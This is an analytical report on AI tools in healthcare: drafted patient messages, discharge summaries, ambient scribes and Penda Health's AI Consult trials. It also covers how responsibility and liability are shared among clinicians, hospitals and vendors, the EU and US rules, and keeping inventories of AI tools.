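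Some of the differences between the AI drafts and clinicians' replies are clinically important. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special training or prompting did so in 2% of their drafts. These models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies. Dartmouth gives the example of a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea who was taking a drug for acid reflux. The AI draft suggested that her diet might need adjusting. The physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant.

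However, the 26% figure probably understates the work a draft saves. The researchers also had several clinicians answer the same messages and treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another. A colleague's reply reduced editing by only 24%, slightly less than the best model's draft did. Clinicians evidently answer the same patient differently, and a physician might happily send a reply that differs from the one they would have written, but the score counts every such difference as editing.

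Neither the study nor the press release establishes how long editing takes, and the team has left measuring it to future work. Dartmouth says physicians may spend more time editing replies than writing them, but it also quotes Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, saying that the improved models could save a busy clinician an hour or two a day. As a rule of thumb, Burdick says a physician who has to change 75% of a message may be better off starting from scratch, and he guesses that the share must fall below 30% before drafts help substantially. His colleagues say drafts already save about a quarter of their time on short messages.

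### Discharge summaries

Discharge summaries should suit AI drafting better than replies to patients, because most of a summary's content is already in the chart. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians revised accounts of 100 hospital stays until each met a quality standard. They edited 31.5% of the AI-written text and 44.8% of the text written by other physicians. The AI figure is close to Burdick's threshold, although he was talking about messages.

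Stanford researchers tested such a tool, MedAgentBrief, in daily use for ten weeks from August 2025. It drafted summaries on a 24-bed unit where 11 hospitalists (physicians who specialise in inpatient care) worked. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, each night the software wrote a draft from the patient's admission history and latest note, revised it using the earlier notes, cross-checked it and added citations. The physicians received the drafts by secure email and could ignore them.

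The tool wrote a new draft for each patient every night, so it produced 1,274 drafts for 384 discharges. Physicians used its text in 57% of the discharges. They rated 100 unedited drafts and found omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and invented content in two. They judged that 88 had no potential for harm, 11 could cause mild harm and one was likely to cause moderate harm. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) gives 21 instead of 11 for mild harm, but the ratings would then add up to 110 for 100 drafts.

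The draft with the moderate rating said that the patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It did not say that the nine-day treatment was over, or that the oral drug was preventive and for an unrelated condition. A family doctor reading it might have thought the infection was still being treated. Two independent reviewers later decided that the summary posed no risk, so the moderate rating was open to dispute.

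These ratings are reassuring about the drafts physicians used, but less so about the tool as a whole. Physicians had used 88 of the 100 rated drafts. They rated 40% of the drafts they used but only 7% of those they rejected, which were presumably worse. The ratings also depend on physicians noticing errors.

More than 65% of the physicians reported that the tool saved them time, according to TechTarget, and nearly a third put the saving at over 15 minutes per summary. The EHR's time logs showed much smaller savings. Of the seven physicians with comparable data from before the pilot, five became faster, by 2.9 minutes at most, and two became slower, by up to 1.5 minutes. The largest drop, from 10.7 minutes to 7.8, could have been due to chance. TechTarget calls 2.9 minutes the average saving, but Stanford describes three minutes as the best case.

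The log counted only time spent in the discharge summary, so it could have missed time saved if a physician no longer had to reread a week of notes before starting to write. It could also have missed time spent reading drafts in email. Neither possibility makes a saving of 15 minutes likely, because the physician with the largest drop had spent less than that on the whole summary before the drop.

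Some of the benefit had little to do with time. April Liang, a hospitalist and co-author, told Stanford that the drafts were especially helpful for patients with long stays whom she met shortly before discharge. One draft included a patient's anemia, which was not central to the admission but which the family doctor needed to know about. A tool that draws attention to a forgotten problem may be worth having even if it makes the summary longer.

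Stanford switched off MedAgentBrief in April 2026, shortly before its EHR supplier introduced a similar product. The pilot's results may not apply to the replacement, and the researchers plan to develop a way to evaluate vendors' tools.

### Ambient scribes

The evidence on staff time is better for ambient scribes than for discharge tools because researchers have tested scribes in randomised trials. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) assigned 238 outpatient physicians at UCLA to use Nabla, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or their usual way of working. Over two months, physicians using Nabla cut their time per note by 9.5% relative to the control group. Those using DAX Copilot cut it by 1.7%, which is too little to distinguish from no effect.

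The physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, and the 9.5% saving is an average over all visits. If all of it came from the visits with a scribe, Nabla would have cut the time on those notes by roughly a third. But physicians chose when to use it, probably for the visits that suited it, so wider use might not bring a proportional gain.

Afshar and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller trial at the University of Wisconsin, in which 66 clinicians started using a scribe at staggered, randomly assigned times. Their exhaustion scores improved, and they spent about half an hour less a day on documentation. A scribe can therefore save time, but how much seems to depend on the product and how often clinicians choose to use it.

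### Minutes, effort and exhaustion

Studies of AI tools measure at least three outcomes: how long a task takes, how hard it feels, and how exhausted staff are. At Stanford, the results differed by measure. Average exhaustion fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, a change unlikely to be chance. Average cognitive load fell from 57.5 to 52.3 out of 100, which could easily be chance. Of the ten physicians who answered both surveys, two became more exhausted and three reported a higher cognitive load. Results also differed by measure in Garcia and colleagues' pilot of drafted messages, where task load and exhaustion fell but time did not change.

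The Stanford researchers' explanation is that revising a draft feels like less effort than writing one, even when it takes nearly as long. This is plausible, and it would also explain why the physicians overestimated the time they had saved. But the pilot had no control group, and the physicians knew they were trying a new tool meant to help them. With ten respondents, an easier autumn for a few of them could also have shifted the average.

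Lower exhaustion could still help capacity over the long run if it keeps physicians from leaving, but it doesn't give staff more time now to check AI output. A manager who mistakes it for saved time could make staff busier. The Stanford unit discharged about five patients a day, so a manager who believed that each summary saved 15 minutes would think the unit had gained 80 minutes a day. Judging by the logs, the gain would be about 15 minutes a day, even if every discharge brought the largest saving that any physician achieved. If the manager scheduled 80 minutes of new work, the physicians would be over an hour short.

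The MedAgentBrief researchers warn that the benefit could disappear if hospitals use the gains to pressure staff to see more patients, according to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians. The pilot did not test this, because it lasted ten weeks and the unit did not use the tool to justify a heavier caseload.

### A second check in Nairobi's clinics

Some of the strongest evidence for AI in an overstretched setting comes from Penda Health's AI Consult, which is not designed to save time. The tool checks clinical officers' work during the visit. Penda runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, with more than 1,000 visits a day. Its clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, see most of the patients and often have no senior colleague to consult.

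Michigan Public (2026) describes one such visit. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened with a stethoscope and heard a sound that suggested a congenital defect, which a specialist later confirmed. She said she would have missed it on any other day. The alert added necessary work for her and the specialist.

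Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, explain how the alerts work. When a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the EHR sends the record so far to a language model, GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

- Green means no concern, and the clinician sees a tick.
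- Yellow means a moderate concern. A bell appears, and the clinician can open the advice or ignore it.
- Red means a possible safety problem. A pop-up appears, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing but can still leave the decision unchanged.

Penda designed this arrangement to use as little of its clinicians' attention as possible. An early version ran the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Another version showed nothing when the model flagged no problems, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. Penda added the green tick to stop this. It also shadowed clinicians, found that slow responses arrived too late to help, and cut the model's average response time to under three seconds.

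Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of its clinicians from January to April 2025, in a study covering nearly 40,000 visits. Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main part of the study, from March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits and one treatment error in about every 14.

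These effects are large for a background check, but there are reasons for caution. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and helped to analyse it. The raters saw only the written record, so a clinician who documented the same care more fully could have received a better score. Physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. About 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

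The error reduction also required staff time that minutes per visit do not include. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which was within the range of chance, and clinicians were leaving many red alerts unresolved. Penda then appointed experienced colleagues at each clinic to coach the others weekly, and sent clinicians figures comparing their use of the alerts with their peers' use. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. A clinic that bought the software without the coaching might get results closer to those of the first month.

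### The Kenyan randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial designed to test whether patients recovered. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

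Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult and 2.0% of those whose clinician did not. The two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics, so the researchers adjusted for the clinic and the clinical officer. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers estimated a plausible effect of between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible.

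AI Consult did improve the clinicians' written work. Reviewers of 2,000 records were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan when the clinician had the tool. In 1,000 cases with red alerts, an expert panel judged 92% of the tool's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it in full in only about 20% of cases and in part in 57%. The researchers added no incentives to use the tool, whereas Penda had done so in the earlier study. The trial also began four days after the rollout in that study ended, so some clinicians in the control group may already have learned from the tool.

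A separate review, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), examined 1,469 encounters at Penda's clinics. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) reports that reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters, and that 67 of these recommendations reached the final record. In 118 encounters, the tool fully removed an existing risk to the patient. Harmful advice was about as common as full removal of a risk, although the second count excludes cases where the tool only reduced a risk. The trial's independent reviewers attributed none of its 33 serious adverse events to AI Consult, but a trial of this size could easily miss a rare harm.

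AI Consult did not save time during visits. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, though the researchers found a difference of no more than a minute in an analysis they added afterwards. Clinicians apparently dealt with the alerts within the usual length of a visit. The model cost about four US cents per patient.

A tool can increase capacity without saving any minutes if it helps staff do more work that meets an acceptable standard. Penda's clinicians could probably do more acceptable work in the same 11 minutes if the standard is a sound diagnosis and plan in the record, but the trial has not shown that they could if the standard is recovery within two weeks. The gain may be smaller where care is already better, and the University of Birmingham says the findings still need testing in higher-income countries.

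## Who answers for an AI-assisted decision

Several parties had a hand in each of the 67 harmful AI recommendations that reached the final record at Penda's clinics. A language model suggested it, a clinical officer kept it, and Penda had chosen to put the model in the consulting room. Someone who asks who was responsible for such a record could be asking about any of four things:

- Responsibility is the duty to carry out a given task.
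- Authority is the power to make a decision or change it.
- Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for how someone did a task and what came of it.
- Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm or accept a sanction for it.

A single mistake can place each of these on a different party. Suppose the woman with pneumonia from the earlier example also takes 10 mg of methotrexate once a week for arthritis. An AI tool drafts her discharge instructions and writes "once a day" instead. At seven times the intended dose, methotrexate can stop the bone marrow from making blood cells, which can be fatal.

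A junior doctor is responsible for checking the draft instructions against the patient's medication list, and he misses an error. The senior physician has authority over the instructions because she signs them and only she can change them. A week later the patient returns with a dangerously low blood count. The medical director is accountable and has to explain to the patient's family and the hospital's safety committee how this happened. If the family sues, the hospital may have to pay, because employers are generally legally liable for their employees' negligence. In the United States, many hospital physicians are not employees, so the senior physician's own insurer might have to pay instead.

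The AI tool made the original mistake, but it can't pay damages, lose a licence or be accountable in the full sense. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) treat accountability as resting on answerability, the ability to reconstruct for a patient the reasons behind a course of treatment.

Problems often arise when someone is responsible for a decision but lacks the authority to change it. *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward* describes a Shenzhen hospital's written rules on who can override AI recommendations. Physicians can override any of them. Nurses can reject a suggested task, such as a reminder to measure vital signs, but must consult a physician before overriding anything about diagnosis or treatment. Under such a rule, a discharge nurse who thinks daily methotrexate looks odd can't correct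 the sheet herself. She has to find a physician first, and may not do so if the ward is busy.

### The case for holding the clinician answerable

Many physicians expect to be blamed for an AI tool's mistakes. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, one psychiatrist says that if a psychiatrist trusts the machine and the patient dies by suicide, it is still the psychiatrist's fault. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US physicians, has published principles along similar lines. Jesse Ehrenfeld of the American Medical Association (AMA) has complained that these principles would make the physician solely liable, according to Law360.

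The argument for holding the clinician responsible is that the clinician makes the final decision, can reject the AI's output, and owes the patient a duty of care. This arrangement also has practical advantages. The patient knows who treated her, and a clinician who must answer for an instruction has a good reason to read it.

Whoever signs a document makes the final decision, but earlier decisions can matter more. Before the senior physician signed the methotrexate sheet, the hospital had chosen the drafting tool, decided whether a pharmacist would check discharges, and set the number of patients she looked after. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), a law article, observes that regulators and hospitals can do some of the governing of medical AI, but that much of it falls to the individual provider in the room.

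A clinician may have a button for rejecting an output but lack the time or knowledge to use it well. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that lists four conditions for effective human judgment: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and a practical way to intervene. The senior physician in the example has the authority and a way to intervene. But if she is as busy as the ward physician with 90 outputs a shift, she has only forty seconds for each. Her knowledge of the system is probably limited too. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* (Shao, Scheideman and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of all 903 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had approved by August 2024. Only about half had a reported study of clinical performance.

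Small differences in effort can also affect whether a physician accepts an AI's diagnosis. At the Shenzhen hospital, a physician reviewing an AI-generated diagnosis in traditional Chinese medicine can accept it as it is but must record a reason for changing it. This rule produces a useful record of disagreements, but it also makes accepting the diagnosis the quickest choice for a physician who is behind.

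The duty of care is the strongest part of the argument, since a physician can't hand it over to software. But it is a duty to take reasonable care, so the law doesn't expect a physician to catch every error. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports that courts in the United States and Germany increasingly ask what a competent physician would do in the circumstances, given the knowledge and resources available. If a competent physician with forty seconds would also have missed the word "day", the senior physician may not have been negligent. The patient would then get no compensation unless someone else was liable.

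So the argument justifies asking clinicians to explain their own checks, but not making them answer alone for an error that others introduced and they had little chance of catching.

### The thyroid nodule

*Clinician in the loop*, an analysis in *The BMJ* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026), uses a routine case to show how a clinician faces risks whether she accepts or overrides an AI tool's output. An endocrinologist sees a thyroid nodule on ultrasound and judges it to be a benign cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If she accepts the output, the patient may receive unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to document her decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If she overrides it and the tool was right, the patient's treatment is delayed and she may be liable.

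The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before acting on them. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that this shifts responsibility for the safety of AI from developers to doctors. The recommendation assumes that clinicians who are already short of time and attention can also guarantee the safety of complex software by detecting and correcting its errors. HIFA's *Who's really in the loop* (2026) summarises a *Lancet* viewpoint that similarly argues that time pressure and institutional constraints often make the review symbolic.

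Medicine has always involved such dilemmas. A worrying laboratory result or a colleague's opinion can put a physician in the same position, and nobody concludes that the laboratory should answer for the biopsy. But an AI tool often can't give the physician a useful explanation of why a nodule looks suspicious, as a colleague could. AI tools may also create many more of these disagreements, each of which takes time to resolve.

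Pozzi and colleagues examine three policies for disagreements between a physician and an AI system: deferring to the AI, overruling it, and asking another physician. They argue that none works in every case. In their example, a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung has a history of bleeding from the gut. A hypothetical AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while Dr Parker, an experienced physician, prefers to monitor the patient without treatment. Guidelines don't settle the question, and either Dr Parker or the AI could be wrong, or both could be partly right. A second opinion would help in some cases, but it uses another physician's time.

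Dr Parker can still be accountable for his decision because he can explain that the patient is stable, has bled before and is worried about blood thinners. If the clot later grows, that explanation will be as good as it was when he made the decision. A hospital that judges overrides by the reasons for them gives its clinicians more room to disagree with a tool than one that looks only at the outcome. Liability doesn't work this way in practice, because a lawsuit begins only after harm, when the outcome is already known.

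### How jurors judge clinicians who use AI

Court rulings would be the best guide to who pays, but there are very few. Tacconelli and colleagues say there are not enough real negligence cases involving medical AI to study. One reason, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, is that most malpractice cases settle out of court and out of public view, and the rest take years.

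The best-known settlement is the one the Texas attorney general reached in 2024 with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises hospital patients' charts. It concerned the company's advertising claims about how rarely the software invented content. Pieces denied wrongdoing. The case shows that a state can use consumer law against a vendor, but it didn't concern an injured patient, so it doesn't help to decide who would pay for the methotrexate error.

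Researchers have therefore used mock jurors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed and another who missed a chest abnormality. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI. A later study with 282 participants, published in March 2026 and described by Penn State, reused the brain-bleed case and varied how often the radiologist read the scan. The table gives the brain-bleed results.

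| What the jurors read | Share who found against the radiologist | Source |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% | Brown University |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% | Brown University |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often the AI's "normal" results are wrong | about 33% | Brown University |
| AI found the bleed and the radiologist disagreed | nearly 75% | Brown University |
| AI found it, and the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI's flag | nearly 75% | Penn State |
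| AI found it, and the radiologist read the scan before and after the flag | 53% | Penn State |

Radiologists fared slightly better with jurors when they agreed with a wrong AI than when they used no AI, but much worse when they disagreed with a correct one. This gives them a reason to go along with the software, particularly when it flags an abnormality. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both studies, told Penn State that patients then bear the cost of extra tests and the anxiety that comes with them. The endocrinologist in the thyroid nodule case would have the same reason to order a biopsy she thinks unnecessary. Neither study tested how jurors would judge her if she followed a false alarm and the biopsy injured the patient.

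Reading the scan twice brought the share down from nearly 75% to 53%, but it takes more of the radiologist's time, and a hospital that wanted this protection for every scan would have to find that time. Telling jurors the AI's error rate takes none of the radiologist's time, though someone must first have measured the rate.

Tacconelli and colleagues studied treatment decisions rather than diagnosis. They analysed responses from 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians, collected in 2023 and 2024. The physicians stood in for the court-appointed medical experts on whom German courts rely heavily. All participants read about a patient with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the physician had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated how reasonable the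 physician's decision was from 1 to 7.

When the AI recommended the standard dose, US adults rated a physician who accepted the advice higher than one who rejected it, with averages of 5.45 and 4.74. When it recommended a nonstandard dose, the ratings were effectively the same, at 5.16 and 5.03. German physicians were more lenient overall but showed a similar pattern, giving 6.03 for accepting standard advice and 5.31 for rejecting it. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not discourage physicians from using AI.

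That result does little to help the physician who signed the methotrexate sheet, because the nonstandard dose in the experiment was a deliberate recommendation that the physician in the story had considered, while daily methotrexate for arthritis is simply a mistake. The participants also read a short story online, which is very different from sitting through a trial with expert witnesses, and they rated reasonableness without setting damages. The two brain-bleed studies and the chemotherapy study all found that rejecting good AI advice looks bad afterwards, but none of them measured how often a clinician who rejects advice ends up in court.

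### The hospital, the vendor and shared liability

The case for holding the hospital liable is that it controls most of the conditions under which the clinician works. It buys the tool, decides where the output appears and sets the caseload. Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, told Law360 that hospital systems should bear some liability if they buy and implement AI poorly. Liability would also give the hospital a financial reason to allow its staff time to find errors.

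The objection to holding hospitals liable is that even a careful hospital may not know how a vendor's model fails, especially a small one without data scientists. A liable hospital might also strengthen its legal defence without giving physicians more time for review, for instance by making them tick a box to confirm that they have checked every line.

Vendors know more about their models than anyone else and can fix a fault for every customer at once. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. The groups have an obvious interest in making vendors responsible, but their argument could still be right.

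A vendor doesn't examine the patient and may not control how the hospital has set up the software. It can also argue that a licensed physician approved the output and that this approval caused the harm. Cohen pointed to developers as well as hospitals but acknowledged obstacles to suing them.

The AMA supports shared liability. The AMA's *Medical Staff Oversight of Hospital Augmented Intelligence* (2026), a proposed resolution, reprints its existing policies. Their main principle is that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know the risks of an AI system and to prevent harm. More specific rules follow from it:

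- If someone mandates the use of AI and the mandate prevents others from reducing the risk, whoever issued it bears all the liability.
- Developers of autonomous AI for screening, diagnosis or treatment must accept liability for its failures and carry insurance.
- Anyone who enforces a contract that keeps flaws or patient harm secret takes on liability for the harm.
- Physicians should not be liable for a tool's performance if they neither knew nor had reason to know of concerns about it.

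The principle gives a fairly clear answer for methotrexate. Confusing the weekly dose with a daily one is a well-known error, and a simple rule in the software could block it at every hospital. The vendor was therefore best placed to prevent it, followed by the hospital, which could have added a pharmacist's check. The answer would be different if the draft was wrong because the physician had changed the dose at the bedside that morning and forgotten to update the chart, since only she could have known about the change.

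The main objection to shared liability is that establishing each party's share can take a lawsuit. The vendor can blame the hospital's settings and the hospital can blame the physician while the injured patient waits. The AMA's rules also have gaps. The rule on developers covers autonomous systems, but most tools in use today leave approval to a clinician. The rule on mandates covers an order to use AI, but not an order to see so many patients that nobody can check what the AI wrote.

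AMA policy also leaves physicians with a good deal of work. Under it, AI can't create records on a physician's behalf without that physician's consent and final review. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) reports that AMA delegates voted in June 2026 to seek laws that let autonomous tools operate only at the treating physician's direction. A developer could reasonably reply that whoever directs the tool should answer for it.

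The proposed resolution would itself add work. It recommends that hospitals' medical staff meet regularly, such as weekly or monthly, to review the outcomes of all patients whose care involved AI recommendations. If there were 100 such patients a week, spending two minutes on each would take over three hours.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI according to risk and divides duties between providers, who develop a system, and deployers, such as hospitals. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) explain in *The EU AI Act* that Article 26 requires hospitals to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system,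 keep its logs, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Fines for breaking the rules on high-risk systems can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 26 doesn't mention time, one of the four conditions in the commentary that Duke Health summarised. A regulator could read "support" to include time, since even a well-trained physician can't oversee much in forty seconds. Until a regulator does, a hospital could argue that training courses and a written policy are enough.

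Diagnostic imaging tools, clinical decision support and triage algorithms are likely to count as high-risk. Dennstädt and colleagues place appointment scheduling and software that indexes documents or translates documentation in the lower risk classes. A tool that drafts discharge instructions could fall into either group. If it only rewords what is in the chart, it resembles the documentation tools, but if it proposes doses, it is more like decision support. For medical devices, the classification depends partly on the purpose the manufacturer declares, so the manufacturer has some influence over which rules apply.

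Most of the Act's duties for high-risk AI do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices. Hospitals could use the delay to prepare, since only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act in an EU study that Dennstädt and colleagues cite.

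In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) lists the four conditions the software must meet. It must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support a health professional's decisions. It must also be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

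The FDA revised its reading of these conditions on 6 January 2026 and reissued the guidance on 29 January as *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The guidance is not binding, and it is more permissive than the 2022 version. Software can now give a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, and the FDA will leave some risk scores unregulated. Mondaq's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* (2026) gives the example of software that proposes a treatment plan, which may include drugs, for a patient with cognitive impairment. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against this software if a provider reviews and finalises the plan.

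The FDA is still strict about urgent decisions, where it worries about automation bias. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) explains the agency's view that clinicians may not be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation when time is critical. Cooley gives needing a response within 24 hours as an example of urgency, while Covington says the FDA has left the boundary uncertain. The FDA would probably regulate a sepsis alert. Cooley notes that the agency's only citation for automation bias is a 2004 aerospace article.

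This exemption substitutes the clinician's review for the regulator's. It depends on whether the software is intended to allow that review, and doesn't require the hospital to give anyone time for it. A treatment-plan tool can therefore reach patients without FDA review and with only a glance from a busy physician.

The FDA is considering evaluating generative AI devices much as physicians are evaluated and credentialed, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), which describes a discussion paper from August 2026. The level of risk would depend on the harm an error could do and on the device's autonomy, which could range from displaying a risk score to prescribing a drug on its own. Comments closed on 19 October, and the paper creates no duties yet. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal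 experts question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

Some states directly regulate the clinician's role in AI-assisted care. Since January 2025, California's Assembly Bill 3030 has required messages that generative AI writes about a patient's clinical information to carry a notice that AI wrote them, with instructions for reaching a human. The provider can leave out the notice if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. Texas's Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, lets practitioners use AI for recommendations on diagnosis and treatment if they review the records it creates and tell patients that they use it.

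California's exception makes sense if the review is real. In the methotrexate example, though, the junior doctor did review the sheet, so the hospital could have sent the patient home without a notice that AI had written it. Neither law sets a minimum time for a review.

### Passing a task on

Even when a hospital has assigned every duty, a task can end up with no one responsible for it as it passes between people. Suppose the discharge nurse does question the methotrexate dose. She phones the junior doctor at 5 p.m., and he messages the senior physician and goes home. The senior physician has already left, and the night doctor doesn't know about the message. When the patient's taxi arrives at 6 p.m., no one has answered the nurse's question. The nurse and the junior doctor could truthfully say they had done their part, and the senior physician could truthfully say they had never heard of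 the problem.

A simple rule would prevent this: whoever has a task keeps it until someone else accepts it. Sending a message only offers the task. The junior doctor would still be responsible for the question at six o'clock and would have to reach the night doctor before leaving. The nurse would know that the question was open and could keep the patient on the ward until someone answered it.

An AI agent can carry out a task but can't answer for it, so a person has to remain the owner. If a senior physician tells an agent to arrange a blood test for the following week, she owns the task until a clinic has confirmed the appointment and someone there has agreed to read the result. The clinic's booking system may confirm the appointment automatically, but that doesn't mean anyone has agreed to read the result.

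Tasks also pass from software to people. When the software in Utah's prescribing pilot refers a renewal to a physician, the patient's supply keeps running down while the referral waits. Someone at the company or the clinic has to be responsible for the request until a physician takes it. The AMA's delegates touched on this problem in June, when they asked that autonomous tools follow best practice for transitions of care.

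Handoffs between organisations are the hardest to manage because no single manager oversees both sides. A hospital may use a discharge summary to ask the family doctor to repeat a blood count in a week. The hospital's log will record that the summary was sent, but not whether the family doctor has read it or agreed to do the test. Under the rule, the hospital would have to follow up until she agreed to do the test.

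Accepting a task takes time, and hospital staff might object that the rule adds work when they are busiest. Software can enforce the rule and send reminders, but the receiver still has to read the request. If receivers are overloaded, unaccepted tasks will pile up with the senders. This would frustrate them, but managers could count the waiting tasks and see where they needed more staff.

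## Keeping track of AI tools and their owners

An AI inventory is an organisation's list of the AI tools it uses, with their purposes, versions, owners and permissions. A hospital can't hold anyone accountable for a tool it doesn't know it has, and it can't tell that a tool has got worse unless someone recorded how well it worked at the start.

### What an entry should record

Two resident physicians propose a simple inventory of each tool's purpose, owner, version, limitations and monitoring plan in *Before 'Shadow AI' becomes the next Shadow IT* (Chief Healthcare Executive, 2026). An agent needs a fuller entry because it can change things. Imprivata (2026), which sells access controls to hospitals, suggests also asking which sensitive systems an agent can reach, which actions it can take and what happens when it behaves unexpectedly.

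The sample entry below is for an invented agent that books follow-up appointments, such as the one for the blood test that the senior physician delegated in the earlier example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool and version | Follow-up booking agent, version 2.3, in use since 4 May |
| Intended use | Booking clinic visits and blood tests that a physician has ordered at discharge; not for new referrals or anything due within 48 hours |
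| Named owner | The outpatient booking manager, by name, with a named deputy |
| Users | Discharge nurses and ward clerks on four medical wards |
| Data access | Discharge orders, patients' contact details and clinic calendars; no access to clinical notes |
| Permitted actions | Book or move an appointment within the ordered dates and text the patient; may not change an order or cancel without rebooking |
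| Performance measure | Share of orders that lead to a booking at the right clinic within the ordered dates; 94% in the first 500 orders |
| Stopping rule | Investigate at 12 or more errors in a monthly sample of 100; suspend at 20 or more, or if a wrong booking harms a patient |
| Review date | 1 November, or earlier if the vendor changes the software |

Recording each tool's version number lets its owner connect a sudden run of wrong bookings with an update the vendor installed the night before. Data access and permitted actions need separate lines because an agent that can read a calendar may not be able to cancel appointments. Several committees may help choose a tool, but one person should own it so that someone can switch it off, even on a Friday evening.

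The stopping rule also depends on staff capacity. If the agent makes 400 bookings a week and a clerk would need five minutes for each, suspending it creates about 33 hours of work a week. A hospital that no longer employs the clerk will be reluctant to suspend the agent, however clear the rule is.

Large health systems keep inventories of their AI tools. According to AHA's *Avoiding Missteps*, CommonSpirit Health, which has 150 hospitals, tracks 260 active AI tools on a dashboard, and its 25-member committee has rejected 17 proposed uses. Reviewing each tool once a year would mean five reviews a week.

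### Tools that nobody approved

An inventory covers only the tools that someone has reported. The most prominent recent figure on unreported tools comes from a survey that Vanson Bourne conducted for Imprivata of 250 US healthcare leaders in charge of identity security or AI strategy. TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* reports that 37% of these leaders described their organisation's way of giving AI agents identities and permissions as ad hoc or unapproved.

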